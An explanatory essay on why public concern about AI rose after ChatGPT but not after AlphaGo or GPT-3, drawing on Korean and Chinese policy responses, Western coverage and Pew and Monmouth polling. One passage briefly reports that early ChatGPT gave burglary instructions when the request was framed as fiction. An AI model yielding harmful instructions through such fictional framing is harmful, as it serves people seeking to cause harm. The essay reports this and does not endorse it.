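# Why public alarm about AI followed ChatGPT and not AlphaGo or GPT-3

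## The three events and the explanations on offer

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) rose in the United States and Europe after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The rise lasted, and within months several of the field's leading researchers were publicly warning about the technology they had helped to create. Earlier systems had astonished people too. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the best Go players in the world, and in 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could write news articles that readers struggled to tell from human work. No comparable rise in concern followed either system in those countries. There are four main explanations for the difference, though it can also be argued that the difference is smaller than it looks.

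### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

AlphaGo only played Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Go has about 10 to the power of 170 possible positions, far too many for a program to search through, and for decades the best programs played no better than human amateurs. DeepMind combined search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A "policy network" proposes plausible next moves and a "value network" estimates who will win, so the program looks ahead only along promising lines. The networks learned from thousands of expert games and then from games AlphaGo played against versions of itself. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and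 beat the European champion 5–0, a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGo*).

The public could watch AlphaGo but not try it themselves. During the Seoul match, DeepMind researcher Aja Huang sat across from Lee and relayed the moves by hand between the program and the board, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. DeepMind retired the program from competition in May 2017. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is retiring* (2017) reported that DeepMind then offered a paper other developers could use to build their own programs, and that it planned a teaching tool.

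GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Its makers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a model of this size could take on a task without special training if the user put an instruction and some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, as good as any specially trained model that had to answer without looking things up. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

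OpenAI released GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 through an API, a programming interface that lets developers build a model into their own products. Users entered text and the model continued it, which OpenAI (2020) described as "text in, text out". People had to apply for access, and by July OpenAI was "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants (*OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, 2020). OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). It removed the waiting list only in November 2021, for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

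ChatGPT came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a later generation that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers, and the company used the rankings to adjust the model further. This is a form of instruction tuning, which makes a language model do what a request asks instead of merely continuing the text. Users type in ordinary language, and each question can refer back to the last answer. In one sample from the launch post, the request is to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. ChatGPT's reply included the fact that Columbus died in 1506, then went along with the premise. The reply from InstructGPT, a sibling model without the training on dialogue, described him as very excited to be there and didn't correct the premise.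 OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes produced confident nonsense.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on a website and seems to have expected little of it. According to a press account quoted on Willison's blog (2023), staff bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in about five days (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026, nearly four years later, OpenAI claimed more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Laurence, *ChatGPT a 4 ans*, 2026).

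### Awareness, concern and alarm

People can talk about ChatGPT without worrying about it. Awareness here means having heard of a system, or of AI in general, whatever one thinks of it. Concern is a stated worry about AI's effects, as measured by survey questions. Alarm is concern that has risen, that many people share, and that they express as a call for action. Elite alarm is alarm among researchers, officials, executives and journalists, as distinct from the general public.

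A person can use ChatGPT every day and not be worried by it, and an official can lose sleep over a system that the public has never touched. OpenAI's own history has something close to both. In June 2020 it kept GPT-3 in a private beta because, as OpenAI explained, it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. It named harassment, spam and radicalization among the uses for which it would cut a customer off. It had form here, having once withheld an earlier text generator for fear of misuse, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) recalled. So the people who knew GPT-3 best were worried about it at a time when hardly anybody else could have been. (Even this is not quite elite alarm, since the company was restricting its own product and not calling on others to act.)

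The first week of ChatGPT was nearly the reverse. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, describes AI specialists getting the chatbot to write jokes, raps and a letter from Santa Claus. They also found that it failed at algebra and gave instructions for burglary when someone framed the request as fiction. A million people had signed up by then. The article's tone is mostly amused. It urges the AI community to minimize potential harm but expresses no alarm, even though awareness was rising quickly.

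The distinction between elites and the public matters just as much for evidence. Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) quoted Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who argued that AI had built "a world that is perpetually waiting for a shoe to drop". He may well be right, but a journalist's account of a mood cannot replace a survey that asks a few thousand people the same question every year.

### Four explanations and an objection

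The explanations differ over what it was about ChatGPT, or about the months after it, that turned awareness into concern and then into alarm:

- ChatGPT was much more capable than earlier systems, and people were reacting to what it could do.
- ChatGPT was free and worked by conversation, so that ordinary people met AI for themselves where they had previously only read about it.
- ChatGPT spread so fast that its arrival became common knowledge (everyone knew about it, and knew that everyone else knew), which made worry easier to voice and harder for officials to ignore.
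- The alarm came from GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, together with the public warnings that prominent researchers gave that spring, and ChatGPT gets the credit because it came first.

One objection is that there is less to explain than this assumes. AlphaGo and GPT-3 may also have worried people, but fewer of them, or people in other countries. Or concern may already have been rising when ChatGPT happened to be released in November 2022. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), published for the match's tenth anniversary, includes a statement in which Lee Sedol describes his defeat as a clear signal to humanity that the world was about to change. This is weak evidence, since Lee was speaking with ten years of hindsight in a piece by the head of the company whose program beat him. At the time, Google wrote in its report on the match that AI was "still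 a long way" from the full range of human intellectual abilities. The general objection is harder to dismiss, and answering it requires surveys from before and after each event.

### What differed between the three

Five features of the events bear on the explanations.

| Feature | AlphaGo (2016) | GPT-3 (2020) | ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the skill | One board game | Many language tasks, usually with worked examples | Many language tasks, from a plain request |
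| Free public access | No | No: private beta on request, then an API for developers | Yes, from the first day |
| Conversational interface | No | No: the model continued a text | Yes |
| Speed of spread | A huge audience within days, but no users | Tens of thousands of developers by March 2021 | A million users in about five days, an estimated 100 million a month by January |
| Stronger successor within months | Yes, after about ten months | Refinements, but no new generation | Yes, after three and a half months |

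The entries on speed rely on uncertain figures. Google DeepMind says that over 200 million people watched the Seoul match but doesn't say how it counted them. At the time, Google reported tens of millions of viewers for the live streams in China and 200 million page views (not people) for a hashtag on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. The British Go Association counted a peak of 99,896 viewers on the YouTube stream of the first game. The figure of 100 million monthly users for ChatGPT is also an estimate, which the Swiss bank UBS based on web-traffic data from the firm Similarweb. Cyprus Mail (2023) compared ChatGPT's growth with that of TikTok, which took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram, which took two and a half years.

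If DeepMind's figure is even roughly right, news of AlphaGo reached more people in ten days than ChatGPT did in two months. Since AlphaGo leads on exposure, an explanation based on speed has to be about how quickly people started using ChatGPT, or about who was watching and where. GPT-3 complicates an explanation based on use. By March 2021 it was running in more than 300 apps and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI figures reported by VentureBeat. Many people were presumably reading its output by then, some without knowing that a language model had written it.

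The successors don't neatly match the alarm either. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo* reports that in January 2017 AlphaGo returned under the name Master and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and that in October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had become stronger still by learning from the rules alone, without human games. In GPT-3's first year and a half, OpenAI released models that followed instructions better and Codex, a version that writes computer code. *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that GPT-4 became available to paying subscribers on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said that it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

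The table shows that neither generality nor rapid improvement was enough on its own to cause lasting public alarm. GPT-3 could already do many different things with language, and AlphaGo had a stronger successor within the year, but neither led to it. This is a weak finding, though, because generality might still matter a great deal once people can see it for themselves, and in 2020 most people couldn't.

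Comparing the three events can't narrow the explanations any further. ChatGPT was free, conversational and adopted very quickly, and neither AlphaGo nor GPT-3 had any of these features. It was also a better model than GPT-3, and its stronger successor came sooner than AlphaGo's did. Because only one of the three events was followed by alarm, every feature unique to ChatGPT fits the outcome equally well, and so does anything else particular to the winter of 2022–23. Laurence recalls that in the autumn before the launch, inflation was high and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen by as much as 25% from its record. People already anxious about money might have reacted badly to a machine that writes.

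The features also caused one another. ChatGPT could hardly have gained a million users in five days if it had charged for access or required them to write code, so evidence that its rapid growth caused alarm is partly evidence that free access did. And GPT-4 reached the public through a chatbot that tens of millions of people were already using. Separating the explanations requires releases that had one of these features but not the others, or experiments that vary one feature while keeping the system the same. Dates can also help isolate the effect of GPT-4, which came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If polls already showed a rise in concern by February 2023, GPT-4 cannot have started it.

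## How people reacted to AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020

AlphaGo alarmed people in one country, South Korea. South Koreans watched it beat Lee Sedol in Seoul at Go, a game with deep roots in their culture, and two days after the final game their government promised a very large sum for AI research. The match drew enormous attention in China, the United States and Europe, but much less fear. In 2020, GPT-3 drew less attention and less fear than AlphaGo had, except among programmers, AI researchers and people who wrote for a living.

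### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

Jeong Ahram, who led Go coverage at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, called the night of Lee's first defeat "very gloomy" and said that many people drank. Korean newspapers ran headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a spreading AI "phobia". Gizmodo's *AlphaGo’s Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* took all of this from a New Scientist story. A year later, the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* took the quotation and one of the headlines from the same story. English-language accounts of Korean fear rely so heavily on that story that they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, and interviews and Korean-language sources are more useful.

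*Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper from a conference on human–computer interaction, reports interviews with 22 people about the match. They talked about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared that it would come back as a threat to human existence. This is close to mind attribution, treating a system as if it had thoughts, feelings or intentions, even though AlphaGo couldn't hold a conversation. The interviews show what form the fear took, but 22 are too few to establish how common it was.

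Other spectators were more charmed than frightened, and many seem to have been both. Kim (2017), in *알파고 사례 연구* ("AlphaGo case study"), describes an audience that felt both enthusiasm and confusion. People asked whether humans could control AI, whether it could bear responsibility and whether it would replace human labor. The professional commentators changed their tone as the match went on. During the first game, one of them, Kim Seong-ryong, said that AlphaGo's uneven play wasn't like a human's, but by the second he was respectfully calling it "Master Al". The Korean Go association gave the program an honorary certificate of the ninth dan, the highest professional rank. Gizmodo relayed a Korea Herald report that adults and children were flocking to Go academies.

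Some of the lessons people drew had little to do with AI. In April 2016 the literary critic Kim Wook-dong (2016) warned in a newspaper column that humans might soon have to kneel before AlphaGo again. As a remedy, he proposed that young people read more literature.

*Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (Soo-Sang Lee, 2017) sorted 1,210 passages by topic from 525 articles about AI, published in the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh between January 2016 and June 2017. Only 127 passages, about one in ten, concerned the AlphaGo shock, the side effects of AI or the future of jobs, while 485, or four in ten, covered the uses of AI and the projects of particular companies. The study counted topics and not tone, so its figures probably miss some of the worry. Twelve passages about killer robots are counted among the uses of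 AI, and another 97 passages are general opinions that could have been positive or negative. Still, readers of these two papers would have seen far more about AI products than about AI dangers.

Attention to AI in South Korea was still growing a year after the match. The two papers published 301 of the articles in 2016 and 224 in the first half of 2017, so the monthly rate rose by about half. Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo in May 2017 accounts for some of the 2017 coverage.

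There is also some sign of lasting concern. In 2017 nearly nine in ten South Koreans believed that the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" would shrink the job market, and 76% feared that technological change threatened their own jobs, according to Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*. The term comes from the World Economic Forum and covers AI, robotics and the life sciences together. The article doesn't name the survey, and without an earlier one to set beside it, it's impossible to tell how much of this AlphaGo caused. (The article also puts the match in the summer, when in fact it took place in March, so its details need some care.)

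### What the South Korean government did

The South Korean government first responded on 17 March 2016, two days after the last game. It would spend 1 trillion won, then about US$840 million, on AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Public money would pay for the core projects of a research institute that several companies were already setting up near Seoul. President Park Geun-hye also announced a council to overhaul research and development. Mark Zastrow reported in *Nature* that Park called South Korea ironically lucky, because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

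More announcements came throughout the year:

- In April the science ministry set aside 100 billion won (US$87.2 million) for supercomputers, an announcement that FKCCI's *S Korea to invest 100 bln won in supercomputers* linked to AlphaGo.
- In May a committee under the prime minister added an "intelligence information industry" to the national technology strategy, as ETNews, a Korean electronics newspaper, reported. It also wanted AI on show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang.
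- In August a science strategy meeting chose AI as one of five engines of growth and approved a project worth 768 billion won.
- In December several ministries published a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society".

These sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Lee Dong-wook, an analyst at a state institute that evaluates research spending, described fierce competition for the new funds, with some applicants relabeling existing projects as AI. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post that officials had paid little attention to investing in AI before the match, but that it became a popular government catchphrase afterward.

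Korean officials also considered the harm AI could do. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a "twofold approach", with one strategy to build up the industry and another to deal with the wider effects of automation on the economy and society. But the second strategy was still a plan for adapting to wider use of AI, and none of these measures limited what a company could build or release.

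South Korea therefore had alarm in the full sense, but it led to an attempt to catch up with Google. One reason may be that officials already had this response ready. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, points out that the World Economic Forum had proposed the Fourth Industrial Revolution just before the match. She argues that "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were both vague enough for people with different aims to misunderstand one another in ways that helped widen support for AI. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, write that the public came to know these terms, and the term AI itself, after the match. Frightened citizens and ambitious officials could both say that the country had to respond to AlphaGo, and the officials decided how.

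### China and the "Sputnik moment"

Go originated in China, and people there followed the Seoul match intensely, but Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. The difference may come from culture in general or from what Go means in each country. Newspaper coverage is an uncertain guide to public opinion, since editors choose the frame and readers can ignore it, but this difference counts against the idea that people feared AlphaGo in proportion to how much they cared about Go.

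The player AlphaGo beat in March 2016, though, was Korean. On 25 May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player who was then the world's best (Martin, 2019). The Chinese authorities had allowed the match to take place in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, but blocked live broadcasts of it inside the country, according to press reports at the time. Officials may have feared a humiliation, or the decision might equally have had to do with Google, whose services China already blocked.

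Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, made the comparison famous in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). The timing seems to fit. In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That month, two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

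There are good reasons to doubt that AlphaGo started the policy, however. A government can't write a national plan of that size in two months, so Ke Jie's defeat came too late to be the cause. Lee Sedol's match in Seoul is a better candidate, but the State Council had already named AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before that match. A three-year AI plan under that policy followed in May 2016. SPRI, a South Korean institute for software policy, lists this plan alongside the AI strategies that the United States, Japan and South Korea produced in the same year, under the heading of competition between national strategies. The American strategies came out in October 2016 and may have impressed Chinese planners as much as AlphaGo's victories did.

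The Sputnik story also suited the people who told it. An investor in Chinese AI stood to benefit from describing a national awakening. The comparison was useful to American newspapers too, and Martin argues that US news about China's AI ambitions drew on an older "China threat" discourse and reinforced it. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that AlphaGo made an existing policy more urgent and easier to justify.

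On either version, Chinese officials took the match mainly as a lesson about competition, much as Park Geun-hye did in Seoul. They did not ignore danger, and the 2017 plan contains passages on ethics, law and safety, but its targets concern the size of the industry and the country's rank in the world. An event can alarm a government and still lead to more AI development, which also matters for interpreting official reactions to ChatGPT.

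### Calm in the United States and Europe

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol got prominent coverage in the West, some of it alarming. The New York Times put it on the front page. In *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" in the news and pointed out that Lee, whom one British newspaper had called the best human player in the world, was fifth in one of the rankings. An article from the University of Alberta, where AlphaGo's lead developer had earned his doctorate, described a move in the second game that baffled every analyst and then helped to beat Lee. The writer thought the move had "sent murmurs through the culture" that a tipping point might be close. The article also discussed the "intelligence explosion", an idea it credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines able to improve themselves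 could soon leave humans far behind.

Stories about threats may even have been the norm in these years. *Contending Frames*, an analysis of AI news by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that stories about AI as an economic gold rush peaked later than other kinds, which suggests that threatening ones dominated at first. So Western readers had plenty of frightening material in 2016, but no lasting movement was calling for action.

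The most prominent warnings had come before the match. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much cleverer than people might pursue goals that people don't share. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that AI could end the human race. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, called for research to make AI safe and beneficial, and thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, began signing it in January 2015. Bostrom had also guessed that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, but it took less than two years.

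One might have expected the people who had signed the letter to seize on this, but mostly they didn't. A week after the match, Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, an article for the same institute, noted that AlphaGo had done nothing to ease fears of an AI takeover. She also mentioned a new survey by the British Science Association in which 36% of the public feared that AI would destroy humanity. Her response was to ask experts in AI, economics and anthropology what the match really implied. This is a measured reaction from an organization whose purpose was to get people to take such risks seriously. (Seven years later it would organize the best-known call for a pause in AI development.)

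Officials were even calmer. They knew about AlphaGo and the warnings, but judged that neither called for urgent action. The White House published two reports in October 2016 and one in December. One was a research strategy whose seven parts, according to SPRI's summary, included long-term investment, the safety and security of AI systems, and their ethical, legal and social effects. Another, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, stated that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. In Britain, a House of Commons committee concluded in autumn 2016 that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, although it wanted a commission to monitor it.

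### Why a win at Go seemed safe

People who weren't alarmed by AlphaGo usually argued that Go is a closed game. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn which moves lead to wins. Very little of ordinary life works like this. A manager or a nurse deals with missing information and with goals that people disagree about, and can't replay a day a million times to see what would have worked better.

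In the week of the match, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. He said researchers knew how to make the icing (learning from labeled examples) and the cherry (learning from rewards), the methods behind AlphaGo, but not the cake itself (learning how the world works by observing it).

People had also seen machines win games before. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Neither victory had changed daily life much. In July 2016 the computer scientist Peter Bentley told Inside Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that games had been one of the main ways to test machine intelligence since research began. On this view, AlphaGo was much better than most experts had expected, but it was still the latest in a series of similar events.

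The closed-game argument doesn't explain the public's calm well, because Go was just as closed in Seoul. If the argument kept Americans from worrying, it should have done the same for Koreans, who on the whole understood the game far better. It explains why experts weren't alarmed, and perhaps why they reassured others, but the typical American newspaper reader probably had no view about closed games. A simpler possibility is that a defeat at Go didn't feel personal to people who had never played it. For South Koreans, Korea Exposé wrote, artificial intelligence was now "personal".

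Go players also had more at stake than everyone else. Lee Sedol apologized to the South Korean public after losing, and when he retired in November 2019 he gave as one reason that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", as *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports. But Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, studied more than 800 posts from an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020 and argues that players responded actively, contrary to accounts of a passive audience. They discussed and reinterpreted AlphaGo's moves, and some helped build an alternative called Leela Zero because DeepMind never let them use the program.

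Minocher calls Go players an "impacted constituency", people affected by a system they have no chance to use. The general public was not even affected. This fits the idea that personal contact with AI made the difference in 2022, though people can become alarmed without it, as they did in South Korea.

The way the companies presented their work may have helped keep the public calm. Research reviewed by Minocher shows how IBM made Deep Blue's chess match look worthwhile by pointing to uses in medicine and science. DeepMind later did the same with protein folding and drug discovery. Paolo Bory, whose work Minocher also reviews, contrasts the hostile story of Deep Blue and Kasparov with a cooperative one in which AlphaGo helps people discover new ideas. Minocher isn't convinced, because much of the coverage still presented the match as man against machine. He seems right about the coverage,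 so the companies' message can explain only a small part of the public's calm.

The anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who worked for the chipmaker Intel, had a different view of what people were anxious about. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Intel anthropologist on why we are afraid of AI* (2016), she said that the anxiety was not about AI itself but about "what it says about us". If people can make something like themselves, they may wonder where that leaves them. Her explanation fits the Korean interviews rather well. This kind of worry also doesn't lead to any particular action, because laws and research programs can't do much about wounded pride.

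### Programmers and critics meet GPT-3

The first people to react to GPT-3 were those OpenAI had let in from its waiting list, who began posting demonstrations on Twitter in July 2020. Sharif Shameem, a developer, built a tool that turned a plain description of a web page into its code. Manuel Araoz, an entrepreneur, published a blog post about GPT-3 and revealed at the end that GPT-3 had written it. These posts spread quickly among people who worked in technology, many of whom were ecstatic.

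OpenAI's chief executive tried to calm them down. On 19 July Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the GPT-3 hype was "way too much", that the system had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes, and that it was only an early glimpse of what AI would do. The article in MIT Technology Review that called GPT-3 shockingly good added "and completely mindless" in the same headline. An opinion cue is a signal from a trusted or prominent person about what to think of an issue, and the cue here, from the person with the most to gain from excitement, was not to get carried away. (Altman said similar things about ChatGPT in its first weeks, so the cue can't explain everything.)

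Farhad Manjoo, a columnist at The New York Times, found GPT-3 amazing but also frightening, partly because he could imagine it doing his job. In August 2020 a student named Liam Porr used GPT-3 to write a self-help blog under an invented name, and one post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular site among programmers. Only a few readers guessed that a machine had written it. People would worry about this kind of deception in 2023, but at the time they treated it as a curiosity.

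GPT-3 reached its widest audience on 8 September, when The Guardian published an essay it had generated under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3 was told to write about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. It produced eight versions, and the editors combined the best parts into one, as they explained in a note at the end. The essay was odd and in places menacing, with a remark that GPT-3 couldn't avoid destroying humankind if its creators told it to.

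But the argument that followed was mostly about the editing. Critics, including a writer at The Next Web, objected that the headline was hype and that readers couldn't judge GPT-3 without seeing all eight versions. I think most readers of the note would agree that the critics were right, but their objections turned GPT-3's most public moment into a dispute about journalism.

Philosophers debated whether GPT-3 showed signs of general intelligence or understanding. At the end of July 2020, the website Daily Nous published short essays by nine of them. David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, thought GPT-3 was one of the most important AI systems yet produced and saw hints of general intelligence in it. Shannon Vallor argued that understanding is work people do together over a long time, and that clever output in a single exchange doesn't amount to it. In an article that autumn,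 Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti dismissed the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI as uninformed science fiction.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 more bluntly. One of their tests was a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. Marcus and Davis were two of the best-known critics in the field, but OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it ran the tests for them. Ordinary readers of their article couldn't try GPT-3 either.

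A few people were alarmed, for different reasons. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed in September 2020 that GPT-3 could imitate conspiracy theorists and the manifestos of mass killers, and they called for safeguards. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, Andy Jones argued in July 2020 that large companies could easily afford models a hundred times as expensive, and that much stronger systems might therefore arrive suddenly. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) about bias, energy use and readers mistaking fluent text for meaningful text. The general press covered the paper, largely because Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over it (Google maintained that she had resigned).

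This alarm came from a small elite, who disagreed about what the danger was. Bender and Gebru's camp regarded the fears on LessWrong as a distraction. No group of leading researchers signed a joint warning about GPT-3.

### Legislators and regulators after GPT-3

No legislature or regulator in the United States or the European Union is known to have acted against GPT-3 or held a major inquiry into it. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act at the start of 2021, but the law mainly coordinated research, and its sponsors had introduced it in March 2020, before GPT-3 appeared.

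The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal grew out of a policy paper from February 2020 and sorted systems by their intended use, such as choosing job applicants or granting loans. A model that could write almost anything had no single intended use, so the proposal mostly did not cover it, apart from a duty to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Member states noticed this gap and in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, began to discuss a draft that mentioned "general purpose" AI. European officials did address systems like GPT-3, but slowly and with hardly any public pressure.

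### Whether other news crowded GPT-3 out

GPT-3 appeared at a bad time to get public attention, because the pandemic dominated the news throughout 2020. OpenAI published its paper in late May, three days after the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, and opened the API while protests were spreading across the United States. The Guardian's essay came out eight weeks before the presidential election.

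Big news does crowd out other stories in this way. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send aid when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Those disasters got less coverage, though the need for help was no smaller. News of a text generator would surely have been easier to crowd out than news of an earthquake.

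It's less clear that pandemic news prevented alarm about GPT-3. Little happened when OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, even though GPT-3 was then easier to get and the news was quieter. If the pandemic had merely delayed the reaction, it should have come by then, although GPT-3 was no longer new and journalists rarely return to an old product. AlphaGo reached the front page of The New York Times during a presidential primary campaign without causing lasting alarm, so more coverage of GPT-3 in 2020 may not have caused it either.

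An algorithm did cause public anger during the pandemic. In August 2020, with exams cancelled, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set school-leaving grades. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had predicted. Students protested in the streets, and the government reversed the decision within days. The formula was far simpler than GPT-3, but it directly affected hundreds of thousands of families, and they noticed it despite the pandemic.

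Competing news probably kept some people from hearing about GPT-3, but it does much less to explain why those who had heard of it weren't more concerned. ChatGPT also competed for attention, since it came out during the football World Cup and nine months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

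## When concern rose after ChatGPT, and by how much

Americans were hardly more worried about AI two weeks after ChatGPT came out than a year earlier, but they were much more worried by the following August. The best evidence is Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), part of a series of polls that have used the same question since 2021. Worry about human extinction, however, was common even before AlphaGo, and it had grown by January 2023, when worry about jobs had not.

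### Fourteen points in under eight months

Pew asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% said they were more concerned. In mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old and already had more than a million users, the figure was 38%. By the survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023, it was 52%.

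The share rose by one point in 13 months and then by 14 points in less than eight months. Each round had more than 10,000 respondents, from a panel that Pew recruits by sampling home addresses at random. In a survey of this size, chance could easily explain a change of one point but not one of 14. In June 2025 the figure was 50%, so the rise lasted but didn't continue.

Because the question weighs concern against excitement, the figure can rise when people worry more or when they are less excited. The share of Americans who were mostly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 15% in December 2022 and 10% in August 2023. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell more, from nearly half in December to 36% in August. Much of the rise therefore probably came from people who already had mixed feelings, and some of them may have changed their minds only slightly.

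Wider awareness of AI doesn't by itself explain the rise in concern. By August, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI had grown by 7 points, to 33%. But in December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard only a little (31% against 39%). If the level of concern within each group had stayed the same, moving 7% of the population from "a little" to "a lot" would have lowered the national figure by about half a point.

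Concern rose at both levels of awareness. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, it went from 31% to 47%, and among those who had heard a little, from 39% to 58%. People who joined the first group after December can't account for its rise. If everyone already in the group had kept the same opinion, practically all of the newcomers would have had to be worried to bring it up to 47%. The group's worried members went from about 8.1% of the population in December to 15.5% in August, an increase of 7.4 points, while the whole group grew by only 7. A good number of people who were already following AI in December must have become more worried about it.

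### Extinction and jobs in the Monmouth polls

Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 Americans by telephone from 26 to 30 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and six weeks before GPT-4's. Sixty percent had heard of products like ChatGPT. The pollsters repeated several questions they had asked 1,005 people in spring 2015, almost a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 |
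|---|---|---|
| Has heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more harm than good to society | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines will hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% | 55% |

The share of people who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled, but the only worry that grew was fear for human existence. The public's judgment of AI's effects on society, jobs and everyday life stayed the same, though its view of the effect on jobs may not have had much room to get worse.

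That 11-point increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Monmouth University gives margins of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 poll and 3.1 points for the 2015 poll, which together put the true increase between about 4 and 18 points.

The order of the questions may also have contributed. In 2023 the pollsters added questions about ChatGPT, AI-written news, students who cheat, facial recognition, and a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. Respondents heard all of these before the question about human existence, so some of them may have had more dangers in mind than people did in 2015. Answers to the questions about jobs, quality of life and overall harm, which came before the new ones, didn't change. This could be a coincidence, since views of self-driving delivery trucks became a little more favorable even though that question came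 after the ones on ChatGPT.

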